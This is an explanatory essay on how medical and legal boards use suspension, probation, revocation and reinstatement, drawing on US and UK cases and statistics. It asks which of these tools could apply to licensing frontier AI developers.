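# Revocation, Probation and Reinstatement as Tools for Governing AI Developers

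## What a revocable permission is

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The holder must meet conditions to keep it, and the authority that granted it can take it away. Doctors and lawyers work under licenses in the United States, the United Kingdom and most other countries, largely because a patient or client often cannot judge the work until it has gone wrong. Legislatures therefore have a regulator check practitioners before they start, and usually give it the power to stop them later.

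In recent years American politicians and policy researchers have proposed licenses for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) discusses how a government could require a license to assemble the computing hardware, to train the model, or to release it. It also discusses the tests a company might have to pass and the agencies that might run the scheme. Like much of the debate at that time, the article discusses at length how a company would get a license but includes almost nothing on how it would lose one or get it back. The professions have been revoking and reinstating licenses for more than a century.

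### One doctor, five terms

Definitions differ from state to state, and Ohio's are unusually explicit, so the example here is an invented family doctor in Ohio, Carol Hayes. She has a medical degree, has passed the required examinations, and has a license from the state medical board. It would be illegal for her to treat patients without the license.

A patient's family complains that Hayes prescribes opioids too freely. The board investigates, holds a hearing and finds that she does. *Section 4731.22* of the Ohio Revised Code requires at least six members to vote for a sanction, and the board votes for **suspension**, a temporary loss of permission. *Rule 4731-13-36* of the Ohio Administrative Code allows two forms. If the suspension is for a definite term, Hayes gets her license back when the term ends, whatever she has done in the meantime. If it is indefinite, the board must list in writing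 what she has to do first, which can include retraining, a medical examination, or a demonstration that she can practice to acceptable standards. The board chooses an indefinite suspension of at least six months, with a course in prescribing and an examination at the end.

Hayes passes, applies, and gets her license back. This is **reinstatement**, the return of a suspended or revoked permission, usually after the holder has proved fitness. The board bars her from prescribing opioids and requires another doctor to read a sample of her patient records every month. She is now on **probation**, which means continued permission under conditions and monitoring, with a heavier sanction possible if the holder breaks the conditions. In California, she might also have to pay for the monitoring under *Business and Professions Code section 2227*. The Osteopathic Medical Board of California's page *Probation*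 states that probation is meant to protect the public and that the board will take enforcement action if a doctor breaks the conditions.

The board could have reached probation more directly with a stayed sanction, which a regulator imposes but does not carry out while the holder keeps to set conditions. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Nov 2016 Jan 2017 Disciplinary Report* describes a real case similar to Hayes's. The board found that a doctor had prescribed controlled substances excessively, suspended the license, immediately stayed the suspension, and barred the doctor from prescribing nearly all such drugs. *Disciplinary Definitions*, from California's Speech-Language Pathology and Audiology and Hearing Aid Dispensers Board, similarly describes a stayed revocation as one that is postponed, with probation in its place. A public register can therefore list a license as "suspended" or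 even "revoked" when its holder never had to stop working.

In the second year the monitor discovers that Hayes has been getting a colleague to sign opioid prescriptions for her. The board orders **revocation**, which ends the license. (The usual term is disbarment for lawyers and erasure for UK doctors.) Under the Ohio rule a revoked doctor may apply for a new license, but she must meet the requirements in force at that time, and the board may hold every earlier violation against the application. The board can also revoke her license permanently, in which case it can never accept another application from her.

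Hayes's revocation is the ordinary kind. Five years later she applies, shows that she has retrained, and gets a license with a new period of probation. Ohio calls this a new license and uses "reinstatement" only for suspended ones. The difference is mostly paperwork, and the line between suspension and revocation is blurry anyway. In another of the North Carolina cases, the board suspended a doctor indefinitely for sexual misconduct and allowed no application for reinstatement for 18 months. If the board never grants that application, the suspension has the same effect as a revocation.

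### How a license differs from other sanctions

Hayes's prescribing could have had legal consequences that did not affect her license. California requires its medical board to explain several of these to anyone who looks up a doctor online. The wording is in the California Code of Regulations, under *Disclaimers and Explanatory Information Applicable to Internet Postings*.

A fine penalizes a past act, and someone with enough money can treat it as a cost of doing business. California's medical board, for example, issues fines for minor violations and does not count them as discipline. Once the doctor pays, the matter is settled and the doctor works under the same terms as before.

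A damages claim requires an injured person willing to bring it. If the patient's family wins, Hayes or her insurer compensates them. According to the California text, a malpractice judgment does not necessarily mean the doctor's competence is below standard. The board reviews each judgment and acts only if it finds a violation of the state's Medical Practice Act.

If a batch of pills is contaminated, the manufacturer recalls it. A recall removes that product from use but leaves the maker free to sell its other products, including next year's version of the same one. A medical license, by contrast, applies to the doctor and covers all the doctor's work. This distinction matters for AI because much of what people call AI licensing is closer to product approval, with a decision for each model. Smith describes both kinds of scheme, including a single license that a company would need before it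 began development and would have to maintain throughout.

A criminal sentence requires a prosecutor, a court and proof of a specific offense, normally beyond reasonable doubt. Prison would stop Hayes from prescribing, but only for as long as the sentence lasts. A California doctor also does not automatically lose the license after a conviction. The board reviews every felony it knows of and applies the same test as for malpractice judgments.

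A license differs from all of these partly because a regulator can refuse or withdraw it based on what the holder is likely to do next, before anyone has suffered harm. Smith gives this as a reason to prefer licensing to liability for the most capable AI, where the first harm might be very large.

The other difference is who has to prove what. An applicant for a license must show fitness, and so must a doctor who wants to return after suspension or revocation. Thin evidence counts against them, whereas in a criminal or damages case it favors the accused. License holders do not always carry this burden, though people who favor licensing sometimes talk as if they did. The Federation of State Medical Boards, or FSMB, notes that state laws require fairness and due process for a physician under investigation, and that a board acts against a license when it finds that the physician has broken the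 law. So Hayes had to prove her fitness to get her license and to get it back, but the board had to make a case for taking it away. The main exception is an emergency suspension, which a regulator orders before deciding the case because it judges waiting too dangerous.

### Three ways to reduce harm

Withdrawing a license can protect people by three separate routes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

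*Incapacitation* means preventing harm by removing the ability to act, whatever the holder's motives. While Hayes has no license, her former patients are safe from her prescriptions, whether she was greedy, badly trained or ill. The ban fails if she practices illegally or moves to a state that does not know about her. (California's board may act on another state's sanction, which closes part of that gap.) For a company that runs an AI model on its own servers, a ban can take effect within hours. It cannot do so for open weights, meaning model parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

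*Specific deterrence* is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the person or firm sanctioned. Hayes, back at work, may prescribe more carefully because she remembers the sanction. The natural measure is recidivism, a further offense or sanction after an earlier one, but the figure is hard to interpret. A low rate could come from fear, but it could equally come from retraining, from monitors reading doctors' files, or from a board that reinstates only the doctors least likely to offend again. A high rate might mean that sanctions do not work, or that boards watch doctors they have already sanctioned more closely than everyone else.

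*General deterrence* is the effect of a possible sanction on everyone else who could incur it. Some Ohio doctors will read about Hayes and reconsider a prescription they were about to write. This is probably the hardest effect to measure, since nobody records the prescriptions that doctors decided against. Researchers have to compare strict boards with lenient ones, or the same board before and after a change, and assume that nothing else differed.

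General deterrence also depends on a credible threat, one the regulator would choose to carry out if it had to. Ohio can do without Hayes because her patients will find another doctor, with some inconvenience. It is less clear that a government would close a company whose models run inside hospitals, banks and its own agencies. If the company doubts it too, the threat will have little effect on its behavior, however severe the sanction in the statute. Incapacitation requires the regulator to act eventually, but it does not depend on what anyone expects.

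### Who grants licenses, and who might need one

In the United States, the states license doctors. *Overview of State Medical Boards* explains that each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories has a medical practice act, which a medical board enforces. Each state's highest court generally admits lawyers to practice and can disbar them, while a state bar or disciplinary agency investigates.

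The United Kingdom has a single regulator for doctors, the General Medical Council. It keeps the register and investigates complaints, while a separate tribunal service hears serious cases and can order a doctor's removal from the register. Lawyers have several regulators. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority oversees solicitors and the Bar Standards Board oversees barristers, and tribunals can take away a lawyer's right to practise. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements for lawyers.

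No comparable body exists for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American leaders. It lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as also building frontier models, along with Chinese firms including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better one.

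*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead uses a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review's summary. A company can tell in advance whether it will cross that threshold. But the threshold measures computing rather than danger, so a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing would fall outside it. Medicine doesn't have this problem because what doctors do is widely understood.

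### The position in December 2026

No US statute requires a general license to develop frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. So a developer has never had to do what Hayes did when she first applied.

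At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework for government review of powerful models. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed an export license before any foreign person could have access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown calls the letter unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned on July 1.

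In substance this was a suspension followed by a reinstatement, though Anthropic had no license for the government to suspend. The government created the requirement for permission and withdrew permission in the same letter. It acted on two products and left the company's other models on sale, which is why Anthropic could object to "recalling a commercial model" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the same statement, Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

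Both the Center for American Progress and ARI call the result de facto licensing. The power to stop a model resembles a medical board's work more than the rest of the arrangement does. A board works from published grounds and holds hearings, whereas the administration had still not released its framework in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats as continued self-regulation. They have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but a company that misses the date will have no license that could be revoked. Three bills before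 Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would create a full licensing regime, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Hayes is one person. She made the bad judgment, she has to retrain, and she fears losing her livelihood. When the board stops her from working, it also stops the practice that did the harm. A frontier developer can dismiss the managers responsible and carry on. It can keep training its next model while the last one is off the market, and a suspension may hurt its customers more than its executives. It also keeps far more records than any family doctor, and inspectors could monitor it continuously. Which features of professional discipline would still work for a company that trains AI?

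## From complaint to emergency suspension

The medical board would not have acted against Carol Hayes if her patient's family had not complained. Boards rely on reports rather than watching doctors at work, and most reports come from people who have no duty to make them and may not recognize bad medicine when they get it.

In the year to June 2025, members of the public made 6,265 of the 9,707 complaints about doctors that reached California's board, according to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Other license holders and professional associations, who are far better placed to judge a doctor's work, made 109. (Colleagues may also have sent some of the 1,155 complaints that the board lists as anonymous or miscellaneous.)

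California law fills part of this gap by requiring some reports. That year the board received 446 reports about malpractice claims from insurers, lawyers, employers and doctors. Hospitals and other facilities sent 127 reports of doctors they had disciplined for medical reasons, and 62 reports of alleged sexual misconduct. Another 45 reports concerned criminal charges or convictions. Required reports are usually more useful than ordinary complaints because an insurer, a hospital or a prosecutor has already looked at the evidence. They can also arrive late, since a malpractice payment may come years after the injury.

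The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that opened in 1990, is meant to stop doctors from leaving their records behind when they move to another state. State medical boards must report discipline to it, hospitals must report certain restrictions on the doctors who work there, and malpractice insurers must report every payment they make on a doctor's behalf. Hospitals must also check it before they take on a doctor and every two years afterwards. Boards do not have to check it, even when a patient has complained, as Wolfe and Oshel (2023) point out in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Patients cannot use it to look up their doctors.

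Even a board that knows about discipline elsewhere may take a long time to act on it. The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) lists 163 such cases pending in July 2026, 34 of them at least a year old. In the United Kingdom, the body that oversees the health regulators found 92 cases of doctors who were restricted abroad but could practice without restrictions in the UK. The General Medical Council had not known about 27 of them, the medical magazine Pulse reported.

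### Where cases drop out

The table gives the number of California cases that reached each stage in the year to June 2025.

| Stage | Cases | Dropped out since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint received | 9,707 | |
| Sent for investigation | 1,012 | 90% |
| Referred to the Attorney General, whose office prosecutes | 445 | 56% |
| Formal accusation filed | 239 | 46% |
| License revoked | 24 | 90% |

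The percentages are approximate because they compare different cases at different stages of a process that can take three years. At the end of the year, 141 of the cases with the Attorney General were still waiting for an accusation. The last row leaves out 14 doctors who lost their licenses for breaking probation. It also makes the board look more lenient than it was, because 60 doctors surrendered their licenses to avoid or end an accusation and 116 went on probation.

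Most cases end at the complaint stage. The board's complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints that year, only a fifth of them because it found no violation. It closed 21% for insufficient evidence and 19% because the complainant did not respond. Many of the rest concerned matters outside the board's powers. A closed complaint therefore does not show that the doctor is safe, and a regulator that assumes it does may miss a pattern of repeated complaints.

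The proportions are similar at two other regulators. The General Medical Council's *Fitness to Practise Annual Statistics Report 2025* (2026) shows that in 2025 its staff made 13,465 initial decisions on concerns about UK doctors and opened 997 investigations, and tribunals erased 48 doctors from the register. For California lawyers, the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists 21,205 new cases and 69 disbarments. Counting all 38 of the California doctors, each regulator revoked roughly one license for every 250 to 310 complaints. This could be because many complaints are weak or because regulators are hard to persuade, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

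Cases against California doctors that were pursued to a final decision took just over three years on average in the year to June 2026. The investigators who handle the more serious cases took 549 days for their part alone. Complaints rose by 24% that year, to about 12,000, and the backlog in the complaint unit grew by 72%. Unless the board steps in early, a doctor can keep seeing patients until the case is decided.

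### What a low disciplinary rate means

The complaint about Hayes might have led to no action in another state. John Harris and Elena Byhoff of the University of Michigan compared all the states using Data Bank records from 2010 to 2014, as Gavin reports in *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*. Boards took 3.75 disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, of which 1.15 were serious. Even after an adjustment to make the state figures more reliable, Delaware's board took 7.93 actions per 1,000 doctors and Massachusetts's took 2.13.

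Wolfe and Oshel's ranking covers 2019 to 2021 and counts only serious actions, meaning those with a clear effect on a doctor's ability to practice, which in their view excludes probation. Michigan came first with 1.74 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year. Ohio was second, California was 27th with 0.83, and the District of Columbia was last with 0.19. If every board had matched Michigan's rate, the national total would have almost doubled, from 1,281 serious actions a year to 2,414.

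Wolfe and Oshel see no reason to think doctors are more incompetent or dishonest in one state than in another, so they attribute the whole difference to the boards. This is mostly convincing for a ninefold gap. Harris and Byhoff also doubt that doctors' behavior varies as much as the rates do. They suspect the rates depend partly on how easy it is to complain, how much a board can spend on investigations, who sits on it, and what standard it applies. A low rate may therefore mean a board is missing or excusing misconduct, which also weakens general deterrence.

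A state's exact place in these rankings is much less informative. Delaware had the highest rate of serious actions in Harris and Byhoff's study but came 36th in Wolfe and Oshel's. New York had the lowest rate in the first study and came seventh in the second. The studies cover different years and use different methods, and Delaware's board takes only three or four serious actions a year. Some rates are also low partly because a board will hear few complaints about doctors it licenses who treat their patients elsewhere. Nearly a fifth of doctors with active California licenses have addresses outside the state.

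The records of doctors whom others had already judged dangerous are better evidence of weak enforcement. The Data Bank lists 888 doctors whose peers, usually at a hospital, had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety. An unpublished analysis by Oshel found that only 52.1% of them had ever had any action taken against their license. Among 9,286 doctors with at least five malpractice payments, only a quarter had ever faced such action. The malpractice figure is easier to explain away, since some specialties attract more lawsuits and insurers settle some weak claims. It is hard to think of a good reason for the 52.1% figure, because although a board will sometimes disagree with a hospital, it surely won't do so about nearly half of the doctors the hospital considers most dangerous.

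California's recent figures are not reassuring either. Of the 127 hospital discipline reports from the year to June 2025, the board had closed 41 and filed an accusation in one. The other 85 were still pending.

### Stopping someone before the case is decided

Three years is too long to wait if a surgeon is operating drunk, so US medical boards can order an emergency suspension, usually called a summary suspension. Under section 4731.22 of the Ohio Revised Code, the usual test requires clear and convincing evidence of a violation, and the doctor's continued practice must present a danger of immediate and serious harm to the public. A doctor who asks for a hearing should normally get one within 15 days. There is no periodic review, but the suspension lapses if the board does not issue its final order within 75 days of the end of the hearing.

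The Medical Board of California counted 30 interim suspension orders in the year to June 2025, up from 13 the year before. Most of the 26 other orders it counted required little new judgment about whether the doctor was dangerous. Six followed automatically from criminal cases, five from suspensions in other states, and 12 from breaches of probation or of an earlier interim order. Half of the 56 orders involved illness or addiction, and only eight involved gross negligence or incompetence. One possible reason is that a failed drug test is much quicker to prove than a pattern of bad surgery.

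In the UK, the General Medical Council can refer a doctor to an interim orders tribunal, run by the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, at any point in an investigation. The tribunal asks whether an order is necessary to protect the public, or otherwise in the public interest or the doctor's own interests, according to the General Medical Council's *Decisions on interim orders (Doctors)*. It decides whether the allegations are credible enough to justify precautions, not whether they are true. The public interest includes confidence in the profession, so the tribunal can suspend a doctor who poses no apparent risk to patients, such as one charged with a serious crime unrelated to their work.

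An interim order can last up to 18 months. A tribunal must review it within six months and every six months after that, and the doctor can ask for an earlier review once three months have passed since the last one. The council needs a court's permission to extend an order beyond its original term, and the court can grant any number of extensions of up to 12 months each. Tribunals considered 350 new cases in 2025. They suspended 55 doctors, imposed conditions on 229 and made no order in the other 66.

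California has two ways to stop a lawyer from practicing before a disciplinary case is decided. One is section 6007(c) of the Business and Professions Code, which lets the State Bar Court make a lawyer "inactive", and so unable to practice, if the lawyer's conduct poses a substantial threat of harm to clients or the public. The order has no fixed term or review interval, but the law requires the main case to move faster than usual. The court also uses this section for lawyers who have already lost their cases, which makes emergency orders hard to count. The State Bar Court of California's *December 2025 Disposition Hearing Public Report* (2026) lists four transfers to inactive status, but each accompanied a decision after a trial, a default or an agreement.

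The second route is a criminal conviction. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that one lawyer went on interim suspension after pleading guilty to three felony counts of signing false tax returns, then lost her license in June 2026 after the conviction had become final. Neither the suspension nor the loss of her license required a prediction about whether she would harm a client.

### Two ways to be wrong

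A regulator that acts early may suspend a safe practitioner, who loses income, patients and perhaps a career over allegations that later prove unfounded. Waiting may leave a dangerous practitioner at work. Early evidence is usually thin, so a rule that reduces one of these errors tends to increase the other.

Ohio's test protects doctors by requiring strong evidence, and its deadlines limit how long a mistaken suspension can last. But the board may have to let a doctor keep practicing while it gathers proof. Suspending lawyers only after a criminal conviction makes a wrongful suspension unlikely, because a court has already settled the facts, but it doesn't protect clients before the conviction. California lawyers can do a lot of harm in that time, so the State Bar also needs the power in section 6007(c).

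The UK accepts weaker evidence at the start. Council staff should refer a doctor if an order *may* be needed. A lack of corroboration does not by itself rule this out, although hearsay or speculation alone may not be enough. To reduce the harm from mistakes, the tribunal must consider whether conditions would be sufficient before it suspends anyone, and it may set a shorter term for a suspension because a suspended doctor cannot work. Fewer than one in six of the new cases in 2025 ended in suspension. Conditions would also be valuable in regulating AI developers, since an order to disable one capability or delay one release would harm customers much less than a shutdown.

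It is hard to measure how often any of these regimes makes the wrong decision. UK tribunals found no current impairment in 34 of the 160 full hearings they concluded in 2025. Some of those doctors may have been under interim orders for months, but others may have fixed a real problem before the hearing.

The two errors also differ in who notices them. A suspended doctor can hire a lawyer and, in the United States, has a constitutional right to a hearing, but the patients of a doctor who is still working may never learn that the board had a warning.

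### Thomas Girardi

Thomas Girardi was a California trial lawyer who stole millions of dollars from his clients. Over four decades, the State Bar opened 205 disciplinary matters about him, 120 of which involved alleged violations with client trust accounts, where lawyers hold their clients' money. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Releases Decades of Girardi Discipline Docs* (2022) reports that at least 69 of the complaints arrived on or after December 18, 2020, the date of a petition to force his firm into bankruptcy, which means as many as 136 arrived earlier.

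The state's supreme court disbarred Girardi in June 2022, after a lawsuit accused him of keeping money meant for families of people killed in the 2018 Lion Air crash. Only three of the 205 matters led to the disbarment, and the State Bar closed another 64 because of it, according to ABA Journal's *State bar finds shocking past culture of unethical and unacceptable behavior*. It closed the other 138 without disbarring him, 13 of them with measures it did not make public.

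In 2021 the State Bar asked an attorney, Alyse Lazar, to review 115 of the closed files. She found that staff had closed some complaints without a complete investigation, and others despite facts that warranted discipline. According to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the review, she found no evidence in the files that Girardi had influenced the decisions, though people seldom record favors for friends in case files.

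A later investigation, known as the May report, did find signs of influence. According to the State Bar of California, two senior officials had made "questionable terminations" of two State Bar attorneys who wanted to discipline Girardi. At least once, Girardi had used his connections at the State Bar to discourage complaints. The State Bar's rules on conflicts of interest had been weak, its records of conflicts were incomplete, and few staff knew the rules well. Courthouse News reported that California's state auditor also found the State Bar was not properly assessing the risk that such conflicts would lead staff to close cases wrongly.

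Clients had been complaining for decades, so more ways to complain would probably not have helped. The State Bar failed to connect the complaints and to keep Girardi's friends away from them. A regulator of frontier AI might find it even harder to keep a developer's friends away from complaints, since it would oversee only a handful of companies and would probably need to hire people who had worked for them.

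The State Bar has since begun automatically checking for patterns of earlier complaints whenever a new one arrives. Lawyers must also report on their client trust accounts every year, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the closed cases. Banks must notify the State Bar when a trust account lacks the money to cover a payment, and they sent 738 such notices in the year to June 2025. These notices can arrive before any client knows that money is missing.

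## Probation: working under conditions

A regulator that has proved its case often chooses a sanction that lets the practitioner keep working. In the year to June 2025, California's medical board put about three times as many doctors on probation as it stripped of their licenses.

### A revocation held in reserve

California's standard probation order is a stayed revocation, and the Medical Board of California's *Manual of Model Disciplinary Orders and Disciplinary Guidelines* (2016) sets out its terms. The board imposes 11 standard conditions and chooses from 23 optional ones, which include retraining, drug tests and a period of actual suspension. The manual is not binding, but a judge who departs from its recommended penalties has to explain why.

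Revoking a license and then staying the revocation avoids an all-or-nothing choice. If Carol Hayes's board could only end her career or dismiss the complaint, some members would be reluctant to do that to a doctor whose one serious fault was careless prescribing, and the board might take no action. Probation lets the board stop the prescribing and leave the rest of her practice alone. It also gives her a reason to settle, since she expects to keep working.

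Eric Gordon, who ran a family and alternative medicine practice in Santa Rosa, settled in this way in October 2016. The board had accused him of gross negligence and excessive prescribing in his care of four patients. He gave up his right to a hearing and accepted a stayed revocation with three years' probation. He also agreed that if the board ever tried to revoke the probation, the original charges would count as true, so the board would have to prove only what he had done since.

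### Gordon's order

The full order appears in the Medical Board of California's *Accusation and Petition to Revoke Probation* (2018). The order barred Gordon from prescribing Schedule II drugs, a tightly controlled group that includes fentanyl and morphine, until he had passed a course in prescribing. He finished the course before probation began, so the ban never took effect. The order also barred him from recommending medical marijuana at all. It required him to log every controlled substance he prescribed or handled, with the patient's name, the quantity and the reason, and to show the log to the board on demand during business hours.

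He also had to take 40 hours of courses a year, at least half of them on chronic pain, on top of the hours every California doctor must complete. A separate course covered record keeping. Gordon paid for all of this.

Gordon had to propose a practice monitor within 30 days. The monitor had to be a doctor certified in pain medicine with whom he had no personal or business ties. If the board approved, the monitor could inspect all of Gordon's records and would report every quarter on whether Gordon was practicing safely. Gordon paid the monitor and was responsible for getting the reports in on time. If he had no approved monitor after 60 days, the board would tell him to stop practicing until he had one.

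Gordon had to give a copy of the order to every hospital where he worked and every company that insured him against malpractice. He could not supervise physician assistants. The board could interview him without notice, and every quarter he had to declare, under penalty of perjury, whether he had kept to the conditions. He also had to pay the board's monitoring costs. Long breaks from practice did not count toward the three years of probation.

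Any failure to comply fully with a condition was a violation, whether it involved a late form or a dangerous prescription. One condition required the doctor to obey all laws and rules of medical practice, so any new misconduct also violated his probation. After a violation, the board could carry out the revocation once it had given him notice and a hearing. If he completed the term, he would get his full license back.

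The board fits the conditions to the misconduct. Consumer Reports' *CA Doctors on Probation as of 4 26 16* (2016) lists one doctor who needed a chaperone in the room with every female patient for five years. For doctors with a drug or alcohol problem, the manual provides for random, unannounced tests under observation. Once a result is available, the laboratory has four hours to send it directly to the board. A doctor whose order forbids alcohol must stop practicing immediately after a confirmed positive test. The board then has 30 days to file a case, and if it misses that deadline, the doctor can go back to work.

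Under the Medical Act 1983, British tribunals can impose conditions on a doctor for up to three years, such as supervision or a ban on certain procedures, without first ordering erasure and staying it. If the doctor breaks the conditions, a later tribunal can order suspension or erasure, but it has to choose the sanction then, whereas a California doctor on probation knows from the first day what the penalty could be. The British system is stricter when the conditions are due to end, because a tribunal will normally review the case before they expire and expect evidence that the doctor has improved.

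California lawyers on probation usually face a stayed suspension, which is a milder threat than a stayed disbarment. They typically file quarterly reports and attend an ethics class. A lawyer who has mishandled client money may also have to file an accountant's report on the trust account. The State Bar only has to show that a breach of probation more likely than not occurred.

### What happened when the monitor objected

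Gordon let a program at the University of California, San Diego, assign his monitor. It chose Albert Leung, a pain specialist, who read six or seven randomly selected patient notes each month. In his first report, in July 2017, Leung judged some of Gordon's practices unsafe. When he visited the office in September, he found that Gordon was giving chronic pain patients infusions of narcotics and sedatives, and that some of the drugs in the emergency kits had expired. Gordon could not show him a single complete patient record, although Leung had asked for several in advance. Leung said the infusions should stop immediately, and in his next two quarterly reports he again judged some of Gordon's practices unsafe.

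In March 2018, eight months after the first report, Gordon agreed to an interim order that barred him from prescribing any controlled substance. The board asked to revoke his probation in April but did not decide the case until January 2020.

In its *Decision* (2020), the Medical Board of California found that Gordon had broken his probation. He had treated one patient excessively, much as he had before, prescribed for others without a proper examination or a documented reason, and kept inadequate records. The board extended his probation by three years instead of carrying out the revocation.

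The judge who heard the case gave several reasons. The violations all came in the first nine months, and Gordon had shown some willingness to improve. Leung had contacted him infrequently and had not told him which patients' notes were at fault. Gordon first learned that at the hearing, two years later. Two defense experts testified that his care was acceptable, and no expert on either side clearly defined the record-keeping standard.

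Leung also had two jobs that did not fit together well. He was supposed to help Gordon improve and to inform on him. When he found a note that recorded a physical examination during a telephone call, he told the San Diego program, which wanted to tell the board, and he stepped down as Gordon's mentor because of the potential conflict. (A defense expert blamed the record-keeping software for the note.)

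A monitor can therefore be independent, qualified and alarmed, and still not give a regulator enough to act on. Leung's reports would have been more useful if they had named the patients and the standard Gordon had failed to meet. Anyone who appoints a monitor for an AI developer should ask for reports specific enough to rely on as evidence at a hearing.

### Whether conditions work

The best evidence concerns doctors with addictions. Most US states have a physician health program, which arranges a doctor's treatment and then monitors their recovery, typically for five years. The doctor signs a contract, and the program withholds further reports to the authorities as long as the doctor keeps to it. This is close to probation, although it is often private.

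*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians treated for substance use disorders* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 904 doctors who entered 16 of these programs between September 1995 and September 2001. The study used existing records of drug tests, sanctions and license status. Doctors had to phone in every working day to find out whether they had to give a urine sample. They gave about four a month at first and one or two a month later.

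The researchers lost track of 102 doctors who moved out of their program's area. Of the other 802, 155 failed to complete the program. The remaining 647 either finished or had their contracts extended, and 81% of them never tested positive, in an average of 94 tests each. Five years after entry, 79% of the 802 were licensed and working, and 11% had lost their licenses. The records showed only one case of harm to a patient, but they would not include harm that nobody detected.

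These results are good compared with those in the general population, where 40 to 60% of people relapse within six months of finishing addiction treatment. But doctors have well-paid careers to lose, and usually more money to spend on treatment. McLellan and colleagues had no comparison group of addicted doctors outside the programs, so they could not separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of treatment or of being a doctor.

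The sample is also biased in the programs' favor. Of the 49 programs nationwide, the study used the 16 that volunteered and had usable electronic records. McLellan and colleagues acknowledge that these may have been among the best funded or best led. Program staff collected the data under the researchers' supervision, and Skipper worked for Alabama's program. The 81% figure excludes everyone who failed. If they are included, 521 of the 802 doctors, or 65%, stayed in the program and never tested positive. Of the 102 missing doctors, 24 left without telling their program, probably to avoid monitoring.

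Other studies have found broadly similar results. Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues followed 100 doctors in Ontario and found that 71% had no known relapse during five years of monitoring (*Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme*, 2008). *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* reports abstinence rates of 56 to 86% among physicians in other studies.

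Some of the benefit probably comes from incapacitation. Only 15 of the 155 doctors who failed in the American study were still in clinical practice at five years, so the programs seem to have been fairly good at finding the people who could not or would not stop. A regulator would want probation to identify such people even if the conditions reformed nobody.

The evidence on retraining is weaker. Arnhart, Wenghofer and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Discipline*, studied 4,061 US doctors whose first sanction came between 2011 and 2015. Boards had required 36% of them to take remedial courses. Within five years, about 27% of those doctors had been sanctioned again, compared with about 40% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for several differences between the doctors, the odds of another sanction were still 40% lower for those who had to take a course.

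That is a large difference in a national sample, but the boards chose who took the courses. They may have picked doctors whose problem was ignorance rather than dishonesty, or who seemed keen to learn, and those doctors might have done better even without the courses. Three of the four researchers worked for the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that order the courses.

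Boards also rarely order a course on its own. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022), by the course provider PBI Education, points out that any of the measures ordered alongside it, such as monitoring, therapy or supervision, could explain a good result. A clean test would require giving some doctors the other sanctions without the course, which PBI considers unsafe. This seems too pessimistic, because a board could assign doctors at random to one of two courses, or to a longer or shorter one, without sending anybody back to work untrained.

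### Objections and reforms

Until July 2019, California doctors on probation had to tell hospitals and insurers, but not patients, as Consumer Reports' *Governor Brown signs landmark law requiring doctors on probation to notify patients* (2018) explains. The Patient's Right to Know Act, the first law of its kind in the country, now requires some of them to tell patients too. According to JD Supra, it covers probation for sexual misconduct with patients, for drug or alcohol abuse that harms patients or makes the doctor unsafe, and for crimes that directly harm a patient's health. It also covers harmful prescribing, but only if the probation lasts at least five years, so Gordon's three-year order would not have qualified.

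Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that supported the law, objected that it leaves out doctors whose negligence killed a patient. Patients would probably care about that at least as much as about a doctor's drinking. The best argument for limits is that a notice might drive away so many patients that probation would effectively end a doctor's practice, as revocation does, and doctors would then stop agreeing to probation. That is a reason to exempt minor faults, but it doesn't justify withholding notice of a death caused by negligence.

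A second complaint is that doctors propose and pay their own monitors. A monitor who wants more of this work has a reason to be lenient. California's safeguards are the board's approval, a ban on personal and business ties, and the option of letting a university program assign the monitor. Gordon took that option and got a monitor who criticized him in every report, so paid monitors are not always lenient. It would still be safer if the doctor paid the board and the board hired the monitor. The AI companies that have agreed to hire their own safety auditors have the same conflict of interest, and no licensing board approves their choice.

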